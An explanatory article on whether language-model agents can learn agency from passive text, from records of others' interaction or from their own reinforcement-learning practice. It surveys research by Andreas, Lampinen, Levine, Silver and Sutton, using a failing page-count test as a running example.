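# Learning agency from text and from records of interaction

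## Agents, passive text and records of interaction

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. People other than its developers wrote most of that text, which includes web pages, books and program code. In computing, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings and responding to what happens. Companies now build agents by connecting language models to tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. Predicting text about people who act differs from acting, however, and researchers disagree about how much of the ability to act can come from such text, how much can come from records of other agents at work, and how much can come only from practice.

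Agency here means the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, reading their results and adjusting. This definition does not imply consciousness or free will.

### The parts of an agent

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to learn how to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses the observation to choose its next action. The state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment. For a programming agent, the state would include every file on the disk and every running process. An observation is usually a small part of the state, such as the text of one file or an error message. A reward is a number that scores an action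 or a whole attempt. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy. Software around the model, called the harness, passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results as text.

The standard mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the current action. A complete record of one attempt is a trajectory, written τ, and its probability is

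p(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s, a and r are the state, action and reward at step t, π is the policy, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all the steps. Only π belongs to the agent. The other factors describe where the attempt starts, how the environment responds and how the scoring works, and the agent usually has to find these out by trying. Reinforcement learning looks for the π whose trajectories collect the most reward on average. Often a discount shrinks rewards that arrive late: at 0.99 per step, in Murphy's example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker solution scores slightly better.

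A language-model agent rarely observes the whole state, so *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models its task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The paper contrasts this with the older use of reinforcement learning to tune chat models, where the model writes one response to a prompt, the response is scored and the episode ends. In that setting, the model's response does not affect what it has to deal with next. *daVinci-Dev* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the many-step version to software repair. Its task consists of a code repository, a description of the problem and a test suite used to determine whether the repair works. The agent chooses each action based on the description and all earlier actions and observations.

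### One failing test, five kinds of data

Suppose a small web library has a function that works out how many pages a list needs. It divides the number of items by the number per page and drops the remainder, so 101 items at 10 per page come to 10 pages. A test that expects the correct answer, 11, fails. A developer runs the tests, reads the error, opens the function and adds one to the result. The failing test now passes but another one breaks, because 100 items come to 11 pages instead of 10. The developer undoes the edit, rounds the division up and runs the tests again, and they all pass six minutes after the first run.

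A few weeks later the developer writes a blog post explaining that this kind of division rounds down, so page counts come out one short whenever there is a remainder, and that rounding up fixes the problem. A reader could apply the same reasoning to counting the buses for a school trip. The post probably omits the commands, the wording of the error and the order of events, and quite possibly the failed first attempt. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses the term passive data for material like this, which holds the results of human reasoning but generally omits the intermediate steps. One of its examples is a text that gives a maths problem and its answer without the derivation. The developer's post at least explains the fix, but it is still passive in the sense that matters for agency, because the model did not cause any of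 it and cannot influence it.

The final code change is more precise than the post because it contains the exact line before and after the repair. On a site such as GitHub, it is often part of a pull request, a proposal to merge a change, which also includes a description of the bug and reviewers' comments. However, Zeng and colleagues point out that a pull request shows which files changed but obscures how the developer found them, what the developer read before editing, and how test results shaped later revisions. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, note that a typical commit (one saved change in a project's history) may be the result of hours of work, including dozens of prompts to an AI assistant, rejected suggestions and debugging attempts. Their recording tool saves a snapshot whenever a file changes and also captures edits that the programmer never saves. In a two-week university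 assignment, it collected 8,239 code edits from 41 students. One replay shows a student spending 11 minutes on a type error that came back three times, because each of the AI's superficial fixes led to a new error and then back to the old one. A finished commit would not show any of this, just as the page-count commit does not show the developer adding one.

A log of commands and outputs records the mistaken edit, the exact message from the second test, the undo and the correction, in order. It shows each action with its consequence, which neither the blog post nor the code change does. How much a log holds depends on the recorder. p(doom)'s *crowd-code*, an extension for the code editor VS Code, captures insertions, deletions, undos, cursor movements, switches between files, and terminal commands with their input and output. An early version produced *crowd-code-dataset-1.0*, which covers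 25 people over six months. A cruder recorder might keep the commands but lose the pauses, or a line that someone typed and deleted before running anything. Even a very detailed log omits the developer's thinking between commands unless they wrote it down. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the developer had tried something else, such as deleting the failing test.

The last output in the same log already reports that the tests passed, but a training procedure needs that result as a number. With a pass or fail score added to the log, the procedure can rank attempts and treat a failed log as an example of failure. Zeng and colleagues had a language model, GLM-4.6, attempt tasks built from real pull requests, up to four times each, and sorted the results into about 18,500 trajectories in which all tests passed and 55,500 in which some failed. A single score at the end does not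 show which steps led to the result, so in the page-count log the mistaken edit also gets credit for the final pass. Some designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress along the way, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The score also misses any error that the tests miss. Without the test for 100 items, adding one to the page count would have counted as a success.

The last kind of data comes from the model in training, which makes its own attempts at fixing the same failing test in the same repository. It might misread the error, conclude that the test is wrong and change the expected value from 11 to 10, or it might open the wrong file and base three further edits on what it found there. The developer's log does not contain the situations that these mistakes create, so it does not show how to recover from them. The model's own attempts contain both the mistakes and their consequences,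 and they change as the model changes. However, they omit whatever the model never tries. If it never rounds the division up, its attempts will never contain the repair, which the blog post would have supplied in a sentence. The model also needs a working copy of the software in which it can run commands. Zeng and colleagues observe that unclear set-up instructions and limited computing resources restrict how many repositories can become such environments.

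### What the data contains and who acted

Discussions of learning from "experience" often conflate what information the data contains (goals, actions, exact outputs, scores) with who produced the actions in it. The two are easy to confuse in the page-count example because both change between the blog post and the model's own attempts.

How much detail a record contains is separate from whether its actions are the learner's own. Keeping only the final edit from a model's own successful attempt leaves data that records the learner's actions but is no more detailed than a commit. The crowd-code recordings are rich in detail but consist entirely of other people's work. Zeng and colleagues built two corpora that also differ in whether they contain real outputs. The larger, at 68.6 billion tokens, rearranges pull requests to resemble an agent's work, with the relevant files first and the edits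 after them. They identified those files by working backwards from the finished change, so the data is laid out like a record of interaction, although nobody necessarily took those steps in that order and no test ran to produce an output. The smaller, at 3.1 billion tokens, comes from real runs by GLM-4.6, so its outputs are genuine, but the actions are another model's.

If a model trained on its own scored attempts outperforms a model trained on text, the cause could be the outputs and scores, which another agent's log could also supply. It could also be that the mistakes were the model's own, which would not be true of another agent's log. Comparing only these two models can't separate the explanations, because the models' training data differs in both respects.

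The same two questions define the three main ways of learning to act from trajectories:

| Method | What the data contains | Who chose the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Situations and actions, without rewards | An expert: a person, a program or another model |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Situations, actions and rewards, in a fixed set | Some existing policy, good or bad |
| On-policy learning | Situations, actions and rewards, with fresh attempts as training goes on | The current version of the model in training |

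Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats acting as predicting what the expert did in a given situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, include a harder variant in which the records contain only the states an expert passed through, so the learner has to infer the actions. They also stress that imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the expert.

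For a language model, behaviour cloning looks much like ordinary text prediction over a log, except that engineers use loss masking to choose which parts of the log the model has to predict. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on a pair of research agents, describes a stage of training in which the model received tool outputs as context and learned to predict only the expert's reasoning and tool calls. The outputs had been collected beforehand, so no tool ran during this stage. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), on a small model for agent tasks, describes a finer use of masking, in which incorrect turns stay in the context but the model does not learn to predict them. In the page-count log, the mistaken edit and the broken test would remain visible, and the model would learn to produce the undo and the correction that follow.

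Offline reinforcement learning can make use of bad attempts, because the rewards mark them as bad. But, as Murphy explains, a fixed dataset does not show the consequences of actions that nobody took, and the learner cannot test its guesses. The distinction between offline reinforcement learning and imitation is not sharp. A team that clones only the passing logs has used the score as a filter, and Murphy lists behaviour cloning among the simple offline methods. It seems most useful to call this imitation as long as the reward plays no part in the training itself.

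On-policy learning needs new attempts after each update to the model, because the old ones came from an earlier policy. Collecting them takes a lot of resources, but the data reflects the current model's behavior. Under pure imitation, by contrast, an early mistake can lead the model into situations missing from the expert's records, where further mistakes become more likely.

Zhang and colleagues describe ordinary pretraining as behaviour cloning on text from the web. This is accurate for writing, because a model that predicts a blog post about a developer's work imitates the blogger's choice of each next word. The developer's choice of each next command is only what the post is about. Much of the dispute is about whether learning to predict the words also teaches a model to choose the commands.

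### How developers train current agents

Current agents are usually trained in four stages, in which the data shifts from passive text towards the model's own attempts. The first and longest stage, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a very large body of web pages, books and code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that such corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, and that models typically read them in stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, too short for most large repositories or long logs. Mid-training continues with hundreds of billions of tokens of chosen data. In NVIDIA's 500-billion-token run, pull requests and the issues behind them made up 41%, whole repositories 20%, repeated pretraining data another 20% and agent trajectories 10%. Because pull requests lack the environment's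 response, the team also added a small share of build logs and similar output. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on selected examples, which for agents often means trajectories from a stronger model. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* raised the agent share of the tokens to be predicted from 5.7% in the first phase of fine-tuning to 68.9% in the last. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives scores for them. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, fine-tuned a model on a teacher's trajectories and then used reinforcement learning to make it better at recovering from errors and exploring other routes. The stages overlap in places. NVIDIA's team, for example, reserves its best trajectories for fine-tuning and puts the rest into mid-training.

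### Three positions

On one view, text contains enough about goals, actions and consequences for a model that predicts it well to acquire most of agency, and later training mainly brings out that ability. On a second view, agency has to come from the learner's own experience. Han and colleagues defend a strong version of this view for reasoning, in which reward-based learning from the start replaces pretraining on passive data. On a third view, which the NVIDIA recipe partly supports, detailed records of interaction can supply most of what ordinary text leaves out, even when someone else chose the actions.

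## The case that text can teach agency

The argument that text can teach agency starts from the fact that agents wrote the text. The developer who fixed the page-count bug had a reason for writing the blog post, held beliefs about how division works and chose what to include. The words depend on all of this, so a model that predicts them well should learn some of it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) develops this argument in detail.

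### Inferring the writer from the words

Andreas borrows a standard picture of agency from philosophy. An agent has beliefs about how the world is, desires about how it should be, and intentions, which are the plans it forms from the two. Writing is one of the actions that follow. In symbols, a writer with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I, which leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D),  I ~ p(I | B, D),  U ~ p(U | I)

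where each ~ marks a random draw from a probability distribution. A language model's training data contains only U. But B, D and I shape every U, so a model that keeps track of them will predict the next words better than one that doesn't. Andreas makes two claims about the models of the time. They sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and those representations then influence what the models write, much as a person's state of mind influences what that person writes.

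A toy experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, and the training data did not label the author or the author's group. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, 64% of the articles that the network generated fitted an author from one of the two consistent groups. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's group from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first group, it wrote like a member of that group 89% of the time.

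Andreas finds the same pattern in earlier work on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and one of its units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Setting that unit to an extreme value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Belinda Li and colleagues studied language models trained on text adventures and simple laboratory protocols, where descriptions of what someone saw alternate with descriptions of what they did. The models' internal states recorded facts such as whether a beaker was full. When the researchers edited those states to make a beaker empty, the models never produced an instruction to pour it out. The evidence on goals comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor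 Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

Most of these results are about writing, such as keeping a consistent tone or answering honestly. The beaker example comes closest to agency, since the model's picture of the world affects which action it describes next, but the model had no real beaker to test that picture against. Andreas accepts this and does not call the models agents. In 2022 they lacked long-term memory and did a fixed amount of computation per word, whereas planning often means searching through many branches. (Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they act, which eases the second problem.) Andreas presents text training as a scaffold. Children learn language through years of live interaction with adults, which would be too slow for training models. A model that already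 has a rough map from beliefs and goals to words should need much less interaction to become an agent.

### Why text has taught models more than video has

Video models have so far not gained the broad abilities of language models, even though video shows far more of the physical world than text does and predicting the next frame looks like a natural way to learn how the world works. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offers an explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), an essay on Levine's site *Learning and Control*. The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows that objects cast on a cave wall.

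Levine suggests that language models may succeed because they have copied the results of human thinking from what people wrote, an indirect way of "scanning human brains", rather than because next-token prediction resembles the way people learn. A video of a street doesn't contain anyone's thoughts about the street, so a model trained on it would have to learn what matters there without that help, a step that a language model can skip.

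Levine expanded on this in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, when Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the essay. He said that a model trained on video from a camera pointed out of a window could spend all its capacity on predicting the clouds and never learn to predict the pedestrians, whereas text has already been reduced to the things people care about. By this reasoning, the developer's short blog post might well teach a model more than an hour of video of the developer's screen.

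Levine's own robots rely on this. His company, Physical Intelligence, starts from Gemma, an open model from Google, and adds a component that produces movements. Levine thinks the pretrained model mainly gives the robots prior knowledge. For example, such a model can make a sensible guess about what happens to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, even if it has no experience of falling.

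However, a copy of people's conclusions does not include the process that produced them, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation needs something like that process. Levine acknowledges this gap, noting that language models acquired some human representations without anyone having to discover how humans learn them. He also doubts that watching without a purpose is efficient. Someone who spends a year watching recordings of sport and only then hears that they will be playing tennis has wasted much of the year, because they did not know what to look for. Levine therefore expects models that control robots to learn more from passive data than models that only watch.

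Researchers at Meta and New York University use the cave image to make the opposite point. According to The Decoder, they call text a lossy compression of reality, so language models can describe the shadows but have never seen the objects. Both readings could be right. Compression makes text easy to learn from, but some of the details it discards, such as the exact wording of an error message, may be ones an agent has to respond to.

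### An experiment in someone else's report

The theory of causation raises a more fundamental objection. An agent has to know what its actions will cause, and it usually cannot learn this from observation alone. Suppose a team notices that a web page loads slowly whenever its list is long. The long list may be slowing the page, or busy days may produce both long lists and slow servers. The team can find out by shortening the list on a busy day and timing the page again. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) on the three rungs of a "ladder of causation". He argued in 2018 that a system that only fits observed data stays on the bottom rung, association, whatever it is trained to optimise. A language model in pretraining appears to be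 such a system.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data need not be observational. Someone who reads a scientific paper learns from experiments without running them. Text from the web contains many reports of experiments, including accounts of debugging. If the developer's blog post mentions that adding one fixed the case of 101 items and broke the case of 100, it reports an intervention and its outcome. A model that learns from the post gets evidence about the effects of that edit without having made it.

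Pearl has since moved in the same direction. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), who wrote *The Book of Why* with him, Pearl said that language models had changed his assessment. In *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, he is quoted as saying that the old restrictions no longer hold when the data is text, because text may carry information from the upper two rungs. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Scientific writing consists largely of causal statements by people who understand the systems they describe, so the patterns in their language follow the real causes. The paper cites a test in which GPT-4 did far better than chance at identifying which of two variables affects the other.

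Willig and colleagues, however, whom Lampinen and colleagues quote, argue that language models only recite causal facts already in their data. Such a model could remember every reported bug perfectly and still could not diagnose one that nobody had reported. For that, an agent needs a method for finding causes, and whether it can learn a method passively is a separate question from whether it can learn facts that way.

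### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues start with an argument that this is possible in principle. Imagine an expert facing a system of variables X₁ to Xₙ with unknown causal links. The expert first intervenes on every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to pursue a goal:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then do(Xᵢ = x)

where do(X = x) means setting X to x by acting on it, and the last action is the one that best serves the goal. The experimenting phase is a routine, so a model trained to predict the expert's actions can copy it. If the model then runs the routine on a new system, the results will contain the information needed to identify that system's causes. All that remains is to choose a good action from the results, and the expert's records contain many examples of that. The argument depends on the model being able to act when it meets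 the new system. Without that, it would have learned to experiment but would have no results to use.

The main experiment tested whether a trained network does this. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links. If a variable had causes, its value was a weighted sum of theirs plus random noise, and the result was then mildly distorted. At each step the agent could set one variable to 4 or −4. After five steps of experimenting, it was told which variable to make as large as possible. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models. It was trained by behaviour cloning on records of an expert program and took no actions of its own during training.

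The researchers also kept D from influencing E, directly or through other variables, in all 1,277 link structures used for training. At test time, the goal was to raise E, and D was on the most powerful route to it. In the hardest version, D itself was the best variable to set, which had never been true in training. The network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so nothing in its design let it apply what it had learned about A and B to D and E. It still earned close to the maximum reward.

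A high reward could have come from a cruder strategy, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four of them:

| Baseline | How it chooses the final action |
|---|---|
| Value | Repeats the experiment after which the goal variable was highest |
| Change | Picks the experiment that moved the goal variable most, and reverses its sign if the goal variable fell |
| Total correlation | Picks the variable most strongly related to the goal variable, taking each one separately |
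| Partial correlation | Does the same while controlling for the other variables |

Suppose the agent sets D to −4 in its experiments and E drops sharply. The value strategy would ignore D, even though setting it to 4 might be the best move. The change strategy would take D's effect into account, but noise can lead to the wrong choice. All four strategies often make the same choice as the expert, so they earn some reward. On both the training structures and the new ones, the agent's choices matched the optimal choices significantly more often than they matched those of any of the four strategies.

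Follow-up tests support the view that the argument depends on the agent acting at test time. When the agent could only watch the variables and not experiment on them, it did much worse, though better than with no information. Variety in the training records also mattered. The agent generalised less well when trained on 428 link structures instead of 1,277, and with 195 it did poorly and overfitted. A large body of text may hold more variety than any of these datasets, but the variety would have to be in experiments and their results, which is harder to measure than the amount of text.

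Intervening on everything is impractical in a real system. A programmer with a failing test, for example, does not change every line to see what happens. A second version of the experiment had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode. A cue showed which five, and the expert tested only those. At test time the agent received cues for combinations it had never met in training, and it quickly learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone. It had therefore learned to adapt its routine to the situation, although the cue meant it did not have to decide what might be relevant.

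The researchers next used a task with images, in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. One of these properties is secretly the correct one, and the agent earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in that property. During its experiments, the agent has a magic wand that changes one feature of an object. For example, it might turn one of several squares into a triangle, then pick up the triangle to see whether shape is the correct property. In the final trial it has no wand, and each object is unique in a different way. The agent learned to do this task from an expert's records and coped with new combinations of features. It also coped with a harder test in which the right object to pick up was never the one it had just changed. In any one episode of the training records, that had been true for at most two of the three properties.

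During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations, such as a sentence saying that the hidden feature was shape and that this object was the only square. Without these explanations, it learned much less readily. In another test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so it was impossible to tell from the records which property mattered. When no single object was unique in all three, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on texture explanations chose by texture. The explanations thus supplied information missing from the actions and rewards, much as the developer's blog post gives a reason that the log of commands lacks.

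Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. Their systems were small and, unlike many real ones, had no feedback loops. Each agent had exactly the inputs and actions its task required, and the expert's records were full of interventions. They expect agents with some interactive training to develop more robust strategies than agents that learn only passively. Imitation also has its own problems, such as self-delusion, in which a model treats its own earlier actions as evidence of what an expert knew.

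### From records of action to prose

The agents in these experiments learned from records of action, with explanations added in the image task. They had read no web pages or books, so their success can't show what ordinary prose teaches. Lampinen and colleagues separately tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They put the colour, shape and texture task into words and gave the model four complete example games in its prompt. In the examples, the correct property was always one of the same two. The model then played a game in which the third property was correct.

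Chinchilla could do this, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable with both. It still did far better than chance when a surprise fourth object appeared in the final trial. However, the result depended on the choice of examples, and the researchers had picked the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition. Performance fell drastically when texture was the held-out property and the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. Texture came last in the expert's order, so those examples never showed an experiment on texture or more than one failure in a row.

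This is the paper's most direct evidence for learning from prose, and it is mixed. Pretraining on text enabled Chinchilla to extend a pattern to a property that had never been correct in the examples. But the pattern, including the order of the experiments, came from four interaction records in the prompt. A test of learning from prose alone would give the model a description of the strategy and no demonstrations, as some later work does.

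An earlier study, *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022), measured what text adds when a model also learns from records. Li, Puig and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 20,000 expert records of household chores in a simulated home. For comparison, they trained the same network from scratch on the same records. On familiar kinds of task, the pretrained model had no advantage, succeeding 87.6% of the time against 90.8% for the model trained from scratch. On new combinations, such as putting a plate in the fridge when the training goals had included plates and fridges but never together, the pretrained model succeeded 58.2% of the time against 47.0%. The paper's headline gain of 43.6% is much larger because it comes from a comparison with simpler kinds of network.

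Most of the benefit of pretraining seems to have come from something more general than reading about plates and fridges, perhaps an ability to combine the parts of a sequence in new ways. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing every word in the inputs with a random other word, so that an instruction to put a fork on the table became nonsense. After fine-tuning on all 20,000 records, GPT-2's success rate on new combinations was 58.8% with random words and 57.8% with numbers in place of words. Ordinary wording helped mainly when records were scarce. With 500 records, it gave a success rate of 22.2%, against about 18% for random words or numbers.

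This result counts against the idea that text teaches agency through what it says about agents, but does not refute it. With 20,000 records, the network could learn what each nonsense word meant from the actions paired with it. A model with few or no records would have to rely on the words' ordinary meanings. GPT-2 was also tiny by current standards and may have known little about housework. When the researchers froze its pretrained weights and trained only the parts around them, success on new combinations fell to 17.0%, so text training alone had not produced a ready-to-use policy.

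Later models can design experiments more successfully. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and six language models a machine and four objects, some of which could switch the machine on. In one version, any one of those that worked was enough, and in the harder version they all had to be present. Each participant chose which objects to test and when to stop, then had to identify the objects that worked and the rule. In the harder version, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials, and 34 of 51 people succeeded. The other models did much worse, with between 1 and 15 successes in 24 trials. All six models had received further training after pretraining on text, including reinforcement learning, so their scores can't be credited to text alone.

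The same study also tested how well people learn from someone else's experiments. A second group watched the tests that members of the first group had chosen, with the same results in the same order. In the harder version, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. The watchers had the same experimental information, as Lampinen and colleagues would insist, but they made less use of it. A third group proposed tests of their own but saw the results of tests that someone else had chosen, and only 12% of them found the right objects. These results come from adults learning about one machine in a single session, and a model that trains on a vast number of reports may not have the same difficulty.

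## The case that agency has to come from an agent's own experience

In the experiment with the machine, adults who chose their own tests learned more than adults who watched the same tests. Some researchers think AI systems, too, have to act for themselves to get beyond what people already know. The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning.

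Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They doubt that it can go much further, because most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model has already gone into training or soon will, and because human data does not contain theorems or technologies that nobody has found yet. In their example, an agent that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago would explain physical events by spirits, and one that learned from the people of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas, and an agent that cannot do the same would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

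This argument works better for empirical questions than for mathematics, where a new conclusion can follow from old facts. It also shows that a learner needs new evidence, but not that the learner must gather it firsthand. As Lampinen and colleagues argue, a learner can use reports of other people's experiments.

### Four changes to how agents learn

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from chat models in four ways. First, they will learn from long streams of experience. A chat model usually carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas a health assistant connected to someone's watch could follow their sleep for months and adjust its advice. It could also accept worse results in the short term for a later benefit. In their account, an agent could learn by any means, including notes in the model's context, so the model's weights (the numbers that training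 adjusts) need not change.

Agents will also act on the world and observe it directly, whereas chat models mostly exchange text with a user. Running code is an early example. Language models first learned to use tools largely from human examples, and later from running code and seeing what happened. The paper extends this idea to telescopes, environmental sensors and robotic arms in laboratories.

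The change to rewards matters most for the claim about a ceiling. Developers often train chat models on people's ratings of responses. The raters have not seen what a response leads to, and they cannot reward a strategy whose merits they fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton want rewards grounded in consequences. A cake recipe, for example, would be scored by someone who ate the cake, rather than by an expert who read the recipe. Similarly, a reviewer who only reads the code might approve the developer's mistaken page-count edit, but running the tests would expose it.

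A single signal such as heart rate would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so the paper proposes a second neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to maximise that combination, while the user's satisfaction gradually adjusts it. The authors say this allows people to correct a bad reward over time but does not guarantee that the agent will do what they want.

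Finally, agents will plan with a world model, which predicts what each possible action would cause. The health assistant could compare the likely effects of suggesting a gym and suggesting a podcast, then correct the model when the user's behaviour differed from the prediction. Agents might also develop ways of reasoning that do not resemble human language.

The paper's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that practice can take a system well beyond its human examples, but it still began with them. Silver and Sutton would build on today's technology, which they describe as a sufficient foundation, rather than start from nothing.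 They also point out that an agent's experience can include people, as a dog's does.

### Goals and consequences

Sutton made a more basic objection to language models in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that knowledge needs something to check it against. A reward defines the right thing to do, so an agent can use it to check whether its earlier beliefs were correct. An agent that predicts what will happen can also compare its prediction with the outcome. According to Sutton, a language model in conversation has no such check, because it does not predict what the other person will say and so cannot learn from the reply. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user might say next. Sutton answered that the model would then only be responding to another question.

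Patel later defended imitation on the Dwarkesh Podcast as "just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose a model draws a token from its own probabilities and earns 1 if it matches the real next token, x*, and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is π(x*), the probability that the model gives to x*. The direction in which training should change the weights is then

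∇π(x*) = π(x*) · ∇log π(x*)

Ordinary next-token training follows the gradient ∇log π(x*). For a single token, the two methods update the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update. So pretraining does have a ground truth, which is the next token in the text.

But the comparison holds only if each episode ends after one token. Whatever the model predicts, its next input comes from the text, so it gets no information about what a different command would have done. Sutton's point about consequences still holds for imitating detailed logs as much as for imitating blog posts.

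According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* (2026), Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries. Generation alone may have that limit, but the argument does not apply to a model that runs its own commands and receives a score, because a test suite or proof checker provides the missing evaluation.

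In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed focus on what happens after training. A released model can use new information in its context, but its weights usually stay fixed. Javed does not object to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. The hosts mention the code editor Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model based on how people use it. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because it pools data from many users and cannot teach one person's copy something specific.

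They want agents to learn constantly because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They are sceptical of artificial training data for the same reason. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, engineers would first have to work out what the right data looked like. When a host pointed out that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator.

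Sutton also argues that animals do not learn from examples of correct behaviour, because nobody can show them how to move their muscles. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil has to discover how to pronounce "Paris". Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's exact mouth movements, he would produce a different sound, because their bodies differ. This argument is persuasive for robots but much less so for software agents. If a developer's log contains a command that runs the tests, a language model can type the same command and get the same effect.

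### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The most famous evidence for learning from experience comes from Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started with random moves, played against itself and learned to favour those that led to wins. It became stronger than AlphaGo, and Silver and Sutton credit it with new strategies that changed how people play Go and chess.

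Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine which position follows each move, so the program has a perfect simulator. In the formula for a trajectory, every factor except the policy is known from the start. The program can examine a line of play without committing to it, and it can play a vast number of games using only computation.

The clear win condition also gave AlphaZero useful rewards from its first games, because one player normally wins even when both move at random. An agent that typed random characters into a command line would almost never repair the page count, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from.

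The people who made the case for experience accept much of this. Silver and Sutton write that the field turned to human data because game-playing agents did not move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that in Go and formal mathematics, the model of what each step does is already known. He thought the hard part was learning the model and then planning with it, and he could think of no system that had done so. His 2025 paper with Silver cites a counterexample, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned a model of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi and planned with it. Javed narrowed Sutton's claim to models built from abstractions that the agent discovers for itself.

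### Replacing pretraining with rewards

Han and colleagues want to repeat the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero with language models, an aim reflected in their paper's later title, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They classify human Go games as passive data because the records contain the moves but not the reasons for them. Data that shows the working, such as "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12", should give a model a better chance of learning to multiply. When the data gives only answers, a model can lower its prediction error through shortcuts. For instance, it can learn from a long list of sums where the equals sign goes without learning to add.

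The two training objectives are

next-token prediction: maximise Σₓ Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with x from a fixed corpus

reward-based pretraining: maximise E[Σₜ rₜ(x)], with x from the model's own policy

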